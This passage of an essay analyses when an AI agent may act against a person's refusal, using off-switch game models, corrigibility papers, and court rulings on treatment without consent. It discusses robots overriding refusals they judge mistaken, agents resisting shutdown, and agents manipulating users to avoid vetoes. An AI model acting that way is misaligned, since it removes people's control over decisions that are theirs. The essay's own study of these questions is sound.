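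When a plan looks good on average, Δ is the probability that it is bad times the average loss if it is, which is the expected loss the human would prevent by refusing. So Δ shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that the plan is good. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, so Δ is 0.5. If Rob is certain that she would like it, Δ is zero.

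### When the human can make mistakes

Real people sometimes refuse things that would be good for them. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U to them. The value of deferring becomes E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0), which can be negative. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 and thinks there is a 20% chance that the human will refuse it, deferring is worth 8 and acting is worth 10. A robot that is certain a plan is good for someone will therefore bypass them if they might refuse it by mistake.

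Between these extremes, the result depends on how uncertain the robot is and how well the human chooses. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the formula

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's real value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The first term is what it gains because her decision isn't random. The robot should wait only if the first term is larger.

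The paper's example of a human who chooses badly is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Few people would disagree, because a toddler lacks capacity, but the model has no threshold for capacity. It places every human on a scale of reliability, so it treats an adult whose choices look poor enough the same way as the toddler.

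The designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches its evidence. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's tastes from her imperfect choices, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. They also conclude that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she values.

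### The woman and her brother

The same reasoning applies to the woman who told her assistant agent not to tell her brother that she is ill. Suppose that telling him is worth +10 if it would be good for her and −40 if it would be bad. She is a fairly good judge of this, and refuses with probability 0.2 if telling him would be good for her and 0.9 if it would be bad.

Before she says anything, the agent estimates a 90% chance that telling the brother would be good, so the expected value of telling him is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = +5. In 100 such cases, telling him would be good in 90, and she would refuse in 18 of those. It would be bad in the other 10, and she would refuse in 9 of those. She therefore refuses in 27 cases, and telling him would be good in 18 of them, or two thirds. After her refusal, the expected value is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 40, or about −6.7, so the agent should keep quiet.

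If the agent starts out 99% sure, her refusal lowers its confidence only to about 96%, and telling the brother still seems to be worth +7.8.

| Probability that telling him is good, before she refuses | Value of telling him | Probability after she refuses | Value of telling him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5 | 34% | −22.9 |
| 90% | +5 | 67% | −6.7 |
| 99% | +9.5 | 96% | +7.8 |

The agent will act against her refusal if it started out more than about 94.7% sure. Above that same threshold, it would not have left the choice to her in the first place. With Wängberg and colleagues' formula, an agent that is 90% sure gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 6.8 from letting her decide and 5 from acting at once. At 99%, it gets about 7.9 from letting her decide and 9.5 from acting at once. The thresholds match because the two options lead to different results only when she refuses.

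An agent that is 99% sure would need three refusals before it gave up, even if each refusal were independent evidence. A person who says no three times usually has the same reason each time, so the second and third refusals would count for less.

The agent can also explain away her refusal, and reach the answer it prefers, by lowering its opinion of her judgment. If an agent that started out 90% sure decides that she refuses good things 60% of the time instead of 20%, it gets about +2.9 after her refusal and goes ahead, even though it has learned nothing new about her illness or her brother.

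### Why a refusal picks out the agent's mistakes

Suppose that the agent is 99% sure but the evidence supports only 70%. It still calculates that telling the brother after her refusal is worth +7.8, but the act is actually worth about −23. The agent can't find the error by checking its arithmetic, because the error is in the starting figure.

Even an agent that rarely makes such mistakes can't safely ignore them. If it acts only when it is very confident, cases where it is overconfident make up a larger share of the cases in which it acts than of all cases, and a larger share still among users who refuse. Imagine 1,000 users with a secret like the woman's. For 100 of them, the evidence supports 99% confidence that telling someone would be good. For the other 900, it supports 70%. The agent judges 810 of these correctly but overestimates the remaining 90 at 99%, so it makes a serious error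 in only 9% of all cases.

The agent is now 99% sure about 190 users, but it should be only 70% sure about 90 of them, or 47%. When the users answer, about 21% of the other 100 refuse, compared with 41% of these 90, because more of the 90 have something to lose. The agent therefore receives about 21 refusals from the first group and 37 from the second. If it acts against all 58 refusals, it is overconfident in 64% of those cases, and the average result is about −12, although it expected +7.8 each time.

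The exact figures depend on the proportions I invented, but the pattern appears whenever the agent sometimes overestimates the benefit and people refuse more often when the benefit is smaller. It would disappear if the agent's confidence were perfectly calibrated, so that 99% of the things it was 99% sure of were true. We would have to measure whether anyone can predict other people's wishes that well, and whether longer reasoning makes an agent more careful or only more confident.

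### When the agent's model of the person is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the best mathematical case for disobedience. It compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders to estimate what she cares about, then acts on that estimate. If the person makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is right, the second robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying, since a robot that always obeys carries out her mistaken orders too.

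The advantage can become a loss if the model leaves out something that matters to her. In their simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that considered irrelevant features along with the relevant ones erred towards obedience and still did better than the always-obedient robot. The woman may fear that her brother would give up a job abroad to look after her. If the agent's model includes her health and loneliness but not his career, her refusal will look like a mistake.

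Watching her for longer won't necessarily reveal the reason. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when two different goals make the same behaviour the best choice, a robot watching a person may never become certain which goal they have. The woman may avoid her brother's calls because she doesn't want him to know, or because she dreads breaking the news herself.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period and test whether its model would have led it to follow each order if that order had been the first. If not, the robot goes on obeying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, answers that this check may depend on the faulty model. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot that can't tell two actions apart may think it has predicted a person's choices perfectly while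 doing the action she never chose.

Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. A plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus where there should be a minus, and calculates that the plan is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain, as recommended in the off-switch game, but both values it considers are higher than the safe alternative's, so nothing the human says can change its choice. She loses 50 in one game out of twenty, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the plan could ever gain her.

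Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides whether to obey it. Hard-coding obedience to the switch raises the average result to +0.9, provided the robot can't avoid situations where the human can use it. Carey therefore wants a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that stops the machine even when the rest of its program is wrong.

A robot may also know something that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that is about to run code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the robot knows which version its code suits, but neither can tell the other. If the robot always waits for permission, the average result is 1. If it runs code for the older version at once and asks only about code for the newer version, which could crash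 the computer, the average is 1.75. The robot therefore does better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

But if the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, she can make every decision herself and the outcome will be no worse. Garber and colleagues' example is therefore a better argument for informing people than for bypassing them. The woman's agent can leave her a message explaining why it thinks her brother should know.

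### Listening to a refusal and being bound by it

Neth points out that learning from someone is different from deferring to her. An agent can listen to Alice, take her "no" into account and book the hotel anyway. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, Rob should book without asking when there is more than about a 1.2% chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants. If Rob is more confident that the hotel is good for her, a smaller chance is enough. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, but they now have to specify the agent's starting beliefs correctly, which may be just as hard.

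All of these calculations also assume that a plan is worth the same to the human whether she allows it or the robot bypasses her. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it leaves out any wrong done by acting without her consent. A designer could subtract a penalty for acting against a refusal, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, however strong those are. In one of his examples, a woman named Ann hears about an investment late in the evening and has to decide before midnight. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgment, though she doesn't claim that it is a bad investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her assessment of the profit at all, rather than another disadvantage to weigh against the expected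 profit.

If a refusal works like this, the woman's "no" bars the agent from acting on its calculation of how much she would benefit if it told her brother. The agent may still use the calculation to decide whether to ask her again. An exclusionary reason can also be limited in scope, so her refusal may rule out reasons about her own benefit but not reasons about danger to other people, much as in the GMC's rules on confidentiality.

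Two separate arguments support treating refusals this way. The first, Ann's, is that the agent's judgment is least reliable in these cases. Among the 1,000 users above, an agent that never acted against a refusal would give up a total benefit of about 162 in the cases where its confidence was justified, and avoid a total loss of about 846 in the others. The second is that the decision belongs to the person. If the agent were perfectly calibrated, the first argument wouldn't apply, and defenders of disobedience could fairly complain that the rule was depriving people of real benefits. The second argument would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the agent's accuracy.

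*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers the closest mathematical counterpart. A "corrigible" agent is one that accepts correction and shutdown. The paper gives an agent five separate goals, with deference first and usefulness last. The agent scores +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting without her, and this score is weighted so heavily that no possible gain in usefulness can make up the difference. The agent therefore waits even for humans who often choose badly. It still weighs deference against usefulness, and the method works only because the design limits how useful any act can be. But the result is much the same as if her refusal had excluded the benefit from consideration.

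Nayebi proves that a machine can accept every correction and still do harm on average, for example if the human fails to stop it when she should. Such a machine is also difficult to build. Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or to cause them to press it.

An agent that can't ignore a refusal may still try to avoid one. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a machine which treats its goal as settled has a reason to make human vetoes less likely, even if the goal is human welfare. It can do this without harming anyone. The woman's agent could ask about her brother when she is tired, or describe the plan so vaguely that she sees nothing to object to. Nayebi's design is meant to prevent this by ranking truthfulness and a working off switch above usefulness.

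### Intelligent disobedience

Some researchers think obedience is the wrong ideal. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses guide dogs as a model. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog refuses to move. Mirsky argues that AI systems that see or know more than their users should sometimes refuse instructions too, because a teammate that follows every instruction can't contribute what it knows.

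In Mirsky's account, the machine starts with a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out the handler's current goal and how she plans to achieve it, then checks whether her plan conflicts with either the standing goal or her own. If it does, the machine can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command to prevent harm.

The guide dog example is persuasive because the handler doesn't want to walk into a car. Like Mill's man at the unsafe bridge, she has made a factual mistake, which the dog can see, and the danger is immediate. The dog also responds by refusing a command to move, which leaves the handler free to object, wait or find another way across. Several of Mirsky's other examples are similar. A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path, and a surgical robot pauses when it detects unexpected bleeding.

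A command *not* to do something is different, because disobeying it means doing what the person has ruled out. This happens in one of Mirsky's examples, where a grammar checker finds a critical error in a legal document, the user dismisses the suggested correction, and the program makes the change anyway to protect the document. But the user may have kept the odd wording because it is an exact quotation. The example also conflicts with Mirsky's own description of such low-autonomy tools, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction.

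In other cases, the machine overrides a restriction to protect people in danger. Mirsky imagines a warehouse robot that breaks through its boundary fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The robot may well be right to do so. Mirsky also suggests that a self-driving car might exceed the speed limit when a passenger has a medical crisis. This is harder to defend, since other people on the road would bear part of the risk.

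Mirsky limits the proposal by saying that research should begin with cases in which the machine and the human fully share their objectives, and that human designers should keep ultimate control. Mirsky also notes that surgery, education and mental health involve complicated goals and slow feedback, which encourages designers to err on the side of compliance. A woman who refuses to let her brother know about her illness may not share the agent's view of what is good for her, in which case the condition of shared objectives isn't met.

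In a related case, her agent could still disobey the way a guide dog does. If she told it to write to her brother that she was perfectly well, it could decline to send the lie and tell her why. She would be free to write the message herself, and the agent would not tell her brother anything she had asked it to keep from him.

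## Court decisions and statutes on emergency treatment without consent

Hospitals presume consent every day when doctors operate on unconscious patients who cannot be asked. Courts have had to decide when this is lawful, and whether a large enough benefit lets a doctor treat a patient who has refused. The leading cases come from the United States, Canada and England, where touching a patient without consent is normally battery, a civil wrong for which the patient can claim damages even if the treatment helped.

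### The emergency exception

Mary Schloendorff entered the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. Her doctors found a lump and wanted to examine it while she was under ether. She agreed to the examination but, by her own account, told the house physician that there must be no operation. She repeated this to a night nurse, who said she understood, and to the doctor who gave her the gas. The surgeons removed a tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene then developed in her left arm, and she lost some of her fingers.

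In *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), a patient said that doctors had operated on her after she refused surgery. The doctors disputed this, but the Court of Appeals of New York had to assume that it was true because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital. Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every sane adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon has to operate before anyone can obtain consent.

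Schloendorff still lost because she had sued the hospital, and Cardozo held that the surgeons were not its servants. He also thought the nurse had no reason to suspect that a distinguished surgeon planned to ignore his patient's wishes. Schloendorff had told three people that she did not want the operation, and it went ahead anyway. A refusal could get lost in the same way when an AI agent hands work to sub-agents.

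A later decision, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., spelled out the exception. The case concerned a nineteen-year-old whose surgeon had not told him that a back operation carried a one per cent risk of paralysis. The operation was not an emergency, and the court ordered a new trial. In a passage that other courts often quote, it said that a doctor may treat without consent when the patient cannot give it and the harm from waiting is imminent and greater than any harm from the treatment. The doctor should still try to get a relative's consent if there is time. A doctor who relies on an exception must also produce evidence for it, partly because the doctor usually holds that evidence.

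The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, adds a condition about the patient's wishes. Section 892D protects someone who acts in an emergency only if he has no reason to believe that the other person would decline. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Shine v. Vega* (1999) quotes the official comment, which removes the protection if he knows or should know, "because of past refusals or other circumstances", that she would not consent. Taken together, these authorities let a doctor treat an adult without consent if:

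1. the patient cannot decide, for example because she is unconscious;
2. waiting until she can decide would expose her to death or serious harm;
3. the doctor cannot reach anyone with authority to decide for her in time; and
4. the doctor has no reason to believe that she would refuse.

American courts often call this "implied consent", but "presumed consent" is more accurate because the unconscious patient has done nothing to imply it, unlike Mary O'Brien, who held up her arm to the ship's surgeon. *The Emergency Exception*, part of a Louisiana State University legal guide, bases the rule on the premise that a reasonable person would not want to go without necessary care merely because she was too incapacitated to agree to it. Other judges say instead that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act without consent. A known refusal defeats both justifications. It contradicts the presumption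 of consent, and in England Lord Goff held in 1989 that necessity cannot justify intervention against the known wishes of a person who was able to form them rationally.

### When the patient is awake and says no

Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital argued for a much broader exception. Catherine Shine, a 29-year-old who had had asthma for most of her life, came to its emergency room in March 1990 after the hospital assured her sister that it would give Shine only oxygen. A blood test showed that she was very sick, and Jose Vega, the doctor in charge, wanted to intubate her (pass a tube into her windpipe). She refused. When the doctors left the room, she told her sister to run, and they reached the exit doors before a doctor and a security guard caught them.

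Vega had the patient strapped down by all four limbs and began the intubation about 45 minutes later. By then a second blood test had shown some improvement, but he had not read the result. She went home the next day. Her family said that she had nightmares, stayed off work for months and swore never to enter a hospital again. In July 1992 she had another severe attack, did not want to go to a hospital, and died. Her father sued, claiming that the forced treatment had led to her death. Defence experts said that with oxygen alone she would probably have died in 1990.

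The trial judge told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency, and the jury found for Vega and the hospital. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ordered a new trial. It held that the emergency privilege "does not and cannot override" a refusal by a patient who is capable of consenting. The jury should have decided whether Shine had that capacity and, if not, whether the doctors could have asked her family. Vega could presume that she would have agreed only if she lacked capacity and there was no time to ask her family.

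Vega had testified that the patient was too confused to decide, citing her combativeness, her attempt to escape and the refusal itself. The court accepted that refusing life-saving treatment may be evidence about a patient's capacity but held that it isn't conclusive. Otherwise, doctors could override any patient who resisted treatment.

If her father was right, the case is also a real example of the argument about trust. The doctor who treated her in 1990 may have saved her life but also left her too frightened to seek help in time in 1992. However, no jury ever accepted her father's account, and one death cannot show how often treatment without consent has this effect.

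The law also covers cases like Enoch's, in which a man who is afraid of needles refuses one and then passes out. LSU Law's *Refusal of Care* advises that a doctor commits battery if he waits until a refusing patient is unconscious and then treats her. If he thinks her refusal is invalid, he should challenge it when she makes it, going to court if necessary.

### Malette v. Shulman

On 30 June 1979, Georgette Malette, aged 57, was in a car that collided head-on with a truck. Her husband, who was driving, died. An ambulance took her, unconscious and with severe head and face injuries, to the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. David Shulman, the family doctor on duty in the emergency department, began giving her fluids to replace the blood she was losing. A nurse then found a card in French in her purse. Malette had signed it, but it was not dated or witnessed. Under the heading "NO BLOOD TRANSFUSION!"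 it identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that nobody give her blood or blood products "under any circumstances". It also stated that she fully realised the implications and had no objection to several substitutes, including the fluid Shulman was already using.

Shulman knew what was on the card. When Malette's blood pressure dropped sharply, he decided that she needed blood to survive, gave her the transfusions himself and took full responsibility. About three hours later her daughter arrived, told him that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it, but he continued the transfusions. Malette recovered very well and later sued him.

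*Malette v. Shulman* (Ontario Court of Appeal, 1990) recounts Shulman's reasons for doubting the card. Malette might have changed her religion since signing it, been pressured by family or friends, or not understood the risks. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor had been able to tell her that she was about to die. Refusals can fail in each of these ways, but a doctor could raise the same doubts about any such card. The trial judge found that Shulman's doubts were honest but "not rationally founded on the evidence before him", and the appeal judges agreed. If he had had evidence that the card did not express her wishes, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

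Shulman's lawyer also argued that a patient has a right to hear the risks before refusing necessary treatment. Since nobody could explain them to Malette while she was unconscious, the lawyer said, she could not make an informed refusal, and without one the doctor had to treat her. Justice Robins, writing for the court, replied that Malette had signed the card for situations in which nobody could advise her, and that it was not for a doctor to second-guess a decision she had based on her religion. He took the fact that she carried the card as evidence that she still meant it. He did not decide whether a refusal must be informed when a doctor has the chance to explain the risks.

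The court also held that neither the public interest in preserving life nor the interest in protecting the integrity of the medical profession justified forcing treatment on a competent adult. Shulman objected that this left doctors in an impossible position, since the family of a Witness who died might sue a doctor for obeying the card. Robins answered that such a suit could not succeed, because people who carry these cards accept the consequences and their relatives cannot later claim that the cards were not meant.

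The trial judge had awarded Malette $20,000 for mental distress, although he found that Shulman had treated her carefully and that the transfusions "may well have been responsible for saving her life". Shulman asked the appeal court to reduce the award to a token sum. The court saw some force in his argument but did not change the award. The off-switch game includes no penalty for bypassing someone, but the Ontario judges treated it as an injury in its own right, even when the result was good.

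### Re T and the three ways a refusal can fail

Two years later, a court in England let doctors give blood to a woman who had refused it. The woman, Miss T, was about twenty. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but her father rejected the faith. T had never been baptised into it, lived with her boyfriend and had told her father that she was not a Witness. In July 1992, when she was 34 weeks pregnant, she was in a road accident and then developed pneumonia. The hospital treated her with oxygen, antibiotics and pethidine, a strong painkiller.

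On the Sunday, after spending time alone with her mother, she told a nurse that she did not want a blood transfusion, though nobody had suggested one. Late that night she was alone with her mother again, in an ambulance, and afterwards she repeated the refusal to a midwife and a doctor. She asked the doctor whether he could use other things, "like sugar solutions". He told her that there were other fluids, though they carried oxygen less well, and that patients seldom needed blood after a Caesarean. She signed a refusal form that nobody had read to her or explained. Her baby was stillborn, her condition worsened, and by Tuesday she was on a ventilator.

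The patient's father and boyfriend went to court. Mr Justice Ward took evidence by telephone from the doctor, who said that the patient had not been fully rational, and at 1.30 in the morning he declared a transfusion lawful. At the full hearing that Friday, the doctor changed his evidence and said that she had understood what she was signing. Ward therefore found that she had had capacity, and that her mother had influenced her without taking over her will. He still allowed the transfusion because he did not think her refusal covered what had happened. The staff had reassured her that she would not need blood, no one had told her that she might die without it, and her father was sure that she would "take blood rather than die".

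In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal reached the same result, mostly for different reasons. Lord Donaldson, the senior judge, thought there was ample evidence that T had lacked capacity, and that her mother's influence would have invalidated the refusal even if T had had capacity. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss left the finding on capacity in place but relied on the mother's influence. Lord Justice Staughton simply agreed that there had been no valid refusal. The judges thus found three possible faults in the refusal: T may have lacked capacity, her mother may have overridden her will, and T may not have meant it to cover a threat to her life.

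There was real evidence for each fault, whereas Shulman had none. Still, the case shows how easily someone who badly wants to help can switch grounds when one fails. An agent allowed to set aside a refusal for incapacity, pressure or limited scope has three chances to reach the answer it prefers. Before it acts, it should at least have to say which ground it relies on and what evidence supports it.

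Donaldson's guidance to doctors is more useful than the outcome. If a patient had capacity when he refused treatment and has since lost it, doctors may not override the refusal by reasoning that he would have changed his mind in the new situation, because this "would be simply to deny his right of decision". They may ask whether he intended his refusal to apply to that situation. A patient might refuse blood only as long as there is an effective alternative, or because he assumes there is one. If there isn't, his refusal no longer applies, he has made no decision about the situation, and the doctors must treat him according to his best interests. Malette's card ruled out blood in all circumstances, so doctors could not have set it aside on this basis.

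Donaldson distinguished what a person decided from what she would decide now. The woman who told her agent not to tell her brother that she was ill may have been thinking of an illness she could manage at home. If she were taken to hospital unconscious, the agent could reasonably ask whether she had meant the instruction to cover that, but it could not argue that anyone in her position would want her brother to know by now. In practice the two questions overlap. Ward's finding about what T had meant rested partly on her father's belief about what she would choose, and when a person's words are vague there is often little other evidence.

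Two other parts of the judgment favour treatment. Donaldson held that the more serious a decision is, the more capacity it requires, so doctors can most easily challenge the refusals that alarm them most. He also held that if it is doubtful whether a patient has refused, the doubt should be resolved in favour of preserving life. This second rule depends on life being at stake, so it would not justify an AI agent booking a cheap hotel when it is unsure whether "no more bookings" rules that out.

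Both junior judges also discussed the damages awarded in Malette. Butler-Sloss agreed with the Ontario court's reasoning but did not believe an English court would have awarded damages in such a case. Staughton doubted the amount but thought the doctor would have been liable.

### Werth v. Taylor

The decision most favourable to doctors is the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Werth v. Taylor* (1991). About two months before her twins were due, Cindy Werth, a devout Jehovah's Witness, filled out a form refusing blood transfusions. Her husband Donald signed another when she went into labour in May 1986. She kept bleeding after the birth, and Dr Cheryl Parsons proposed a minor operation to scrape the lining of her uterus.

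Parsons asked the couple whether they would refuse blood even if Cindy was dying. Cindy recalled Donald saying that he didn't want her to have blood but didn't want her to die either, and that they wanted the alternative treatment. But Donald testified that he had said no to blood even if she were to die, and that Cindy felt the same. Parsons found him "wishy-washy". According to the couple, she then assured them the operation was routine and there would be no problem.

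The bleeding continued while Cindy was under anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist, Michael Taylor, ordered blood. Parsons told him that the patient was a Jehovah's Witness. As she remembered it, he replied something like "that may be, but she needs the blood". The Werths sued him for battery, and the courts dismissed the claim without a trial. The Michigan judges held that only a "fully informed, contemporaneous decision" by the patient could outweigh medical necessity. Cindy had refused when death did not seem possible and was unconscious when the danger came, so the judges treated her consent as implied.

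This reasoning seems to allow doctors to presume consent from someone who has refused, but it is too broad. An unconscious patient can never refuse at the moment of treatment, so no card or form could protect her, however clear it was. The court called its holding narrow, yet Malette would have lost under the same reasoning. The judges also relied on a Pennsylvania case in which an unconscious man's parents had refused blood for him and the court dismissed their view as speculation by third parties, whereas Cindy Werth had signed her own form.

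A better defence of the result is that she had refused blood only for a routine operation, not for an emergency. Staughton read the case this way in *Re T*, as a refusal that did not extend to quite different circumstances. But Donald testified that they had refused blood "even if she was to die", which seems a good reason to have let a jury decide. Taylor's remark also suggests that he was not interpreting the forms at all. He acknowledged the refusal and overrode it because she needed blood, and the judges presumed her consent afterwards.

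Well-meaning carers helped to narrow the refusals of both T and Cindy Werth by telling them that blood was unlikely to be needed. The courts later held that neither woman had refused blood in an emergency. If a reassurance can limit a refusal, anyone who expects to want a way around the refusal has a reason to reassure the person refusing. An agent could tell its user that it was very unlikely to need to contact her brother, and later claim that her refusal had assumed this. The remedy is to ask her seriously, while she can still answer, whether she would still refuse if contacting him became necessary.

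Judgments like these are good evidence about distinctions, such as why one signed refusal binds a doctor and another doesn't, because lawyers on each side attack those distinctions with a life or a career at stake and the judges have to explain them. They are poor evidence of how often doctors guess correctly what a patient wants. Few cases deal directly with the emergency exception, as LSU Law's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* points out, and one of those few concerned a very drunk patient whom doctors treated under restraint. Patients who are grateful for a transfusion have no reason to sue, and if a patient dies because her doctors obeyed her card, nobody can find out whether she would have changed her mind. T couldn't tell the judges what she wanted either, because she was still unconscious when they gave their reasons.

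### England's Mental Capacity Act

Staughton complained in *Re T* that a doctor faced with a doubtful refusal could be liable for treating and liable for not treating, and that acting in good faith would not protect him. Parliament later addressed this in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales. Under section 24, an adult with capacity may make an "advance decision" to refuse a specified treatment if she later lacks the capacity to consent to it. She may use everyday language, and she may withdraw the decision at any time while she has capacity. (Compulsory psychiatric treatment has its own rules.)

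Under section 25, the advance decision must be both valid and applicable. It is not valid if she has withdrawn it, has since given an attorney authority over the same treatment, or has done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. It is not applicable if she still has capacity, if the treatment is not the one she specified, or if any circumstances she specified are absent. If the decision refuses life-sustaining treatment, she must also state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and the document must be in writing, signed and witnessed.

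Malette's card would not meet these formalities because it had no witness. An English doctor would still have to consider it as evidence of her wishes when deciding what was in her best interests, but it would not be binding as an advance decision. The formalities would also have helped T and the Werths, because someone would have had to ask them plainly about death. But some people who mean exactly what they wrote will lose the protection because they didn't know the rules.

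An advance decision doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which the person did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. This provision brings back hypothetical reasoning close to the kind Donaldson had forbidden, because someone must judge how she would have reacted. But there must first be a circumstance she did not anticipate, such as a treatment that did not exist when she signed. If she wrote that her refusal applied even when death was close, a doctor cannot use the provision merely because he thinks she would change her mind at that point.

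Section 26 gives a valid and applicable advance decision the same effect as a refusal made by a patient with capacity at the time. It also deals with Staughton's dilemma. A doctor who treats is not liable unless he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, and a doctor who withholds treatment is not liable if he reasonably believed that one did. While a court is resolving a dispute, doctors may give life-sustaining treatment and prevent serious deterioration. This lets doctors keep the patient alive without presuming that she consented, but if her refusal turns out to be valid, she will already have received the treatment she refused.

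### Research on people who cannot consent

American law also allows some experiments on unconscious patients without their consent. Some treatments for cardiac arrest or severe head injury have to begin within minutes, so researchers could not test them if they had to ask first. In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule for such trials, 21 CFR 50.24.

An ethics board and an independent doctor must agree that the patients are in a life-threatening situation, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that taking part could benefit the patients directly. Researchers must also have no way to get consent in time from the patients or their legal representatives, or to identify likely patients in advance. Before the trial starts, they must publicise it and consult the communities where it will take place. During the time available for treatment, they must try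 to reach a representative or, failing that, a family member who can object. Afterwards, they must tell the patient or her family as soon as possible, and she may leave the trial.

Many trials also let people opt out beforehand, often by wearing a bracelet or carrying a tag that tells ambulance crews not to enrol them. This is an express refusal, and researchers must respect it. But most people who live near a trial never hear of it. If silence permits an act only when the person had a real chance to object, their silence counts for very little. The rule is easier to defend as a limited exception to consent, with other safeguards in its place, than as a presumption that everyone without a bracelet has agreed.

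Neal Dickert, a doctor and bioethicist, and colleagues interviewed people enrolled in this way in American trials of treatments for prolonged seizures and brain injury, as well as some patients' relatives. Most were glad to have been included, and a minority objected. This is reassuring about the typical patient, but the interviewers could hear only from people who had survived or had relatives to speak for them, and who were willing to talk. These patients also hadn't refused the trial beforehand, so their approval is no guide to how someone wearing a bracelet would feel if a crew enrolled her anyway.

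## Organ donation: population evidence on presumed consent

Opt-out organ donation is the largest test of treating silence as permission. Well over 100 million people live under opt-out laws, and British hospitals publish figures on what happens when a patient has agreed to donate, refused or said nothing.

### What the laws permit

Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979. It lets doctors remove organs from people who left no express record of opposition (BOE, 1979). A later decree, *Real Decreto 1723/2012* (BOE, 2012), sets out how staff should look for an objection, which includes asking relatives and checking the papers the dead person was carrying.

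Wales followed in December 2015. The *Human Transplantation (Wales) Act 2013* deems an adult to have consented unless an exception applies. According to the Act's official notes, deemed consent never applies to a living adult, and a decision the person made before death replaces it. The presumption also excludes people who had lived in Wales for less than a year or had long lacked the capacity to understand it. A relative or friend can override it with evidence that the person's most recent view was against donation. The Act also makes it an offence to transplant organs without consent.

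England's *Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, which took effect in May 2020, deems consent only if the person made no decision of her own and appointed nobody to decide for her. Relatives can stop the donation by providing information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that she would not have consented. English law therefore allows an inference about her wishes to prevent a donation she never refused, but not to override a refusal.

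The Netherlands makes more effort to get an answer. Parliament passed its law in 2018 (Staatsblad, 2018), and it took effect in July 2020. According to the law firm VBK's *De donorwet*, the government writes to every adult who has not registered a choice and writes again if she doesn't reply within six weeks. If she still hasn't replied after six more weeks, it registers her as having "no objection". VGN (2020), an association of Dutch disability care providers, tells its members that this entry differs from a "yes" because the choice has in effect been made for the person. Doctors tell relatives what the register contains and, as the Eerste Kamer's *Evaluatie van de gewijzigde Wet op orgaandonatie* notes, how they intend to act on a "yes" or a "no objection".

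None of these four laws lets doctors set aside a registered refusal because they think the person would have agreed. If her relatives know that she later changed her mind, her new decision replaces the refusal, and following it does not override her.

### What happens in British hospitals

Before a donation, hospital staff talk to the family, even if the patient registered a decision. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt Out Legislation Summary Report* (2025) groups these conversations by what the patient had done about donation. The figures below cover the whole UK from April 2024 to March 2025.

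| What the patient had done | Conversations | Ended in consent |
|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 1,292 | 86.5% |
| Said nothing, and the presumption applied | 1,003 | 48.2% |
| Said nothing, and the presumption did not apply (children, for example) | 300 | 37.7% |
| Said no | 316 | 0% |

The zero is consistent with the statutes, though it is partly a matter of definition, since staff would probably have classified a patient differently if her relatives had shown she had changed her mind.

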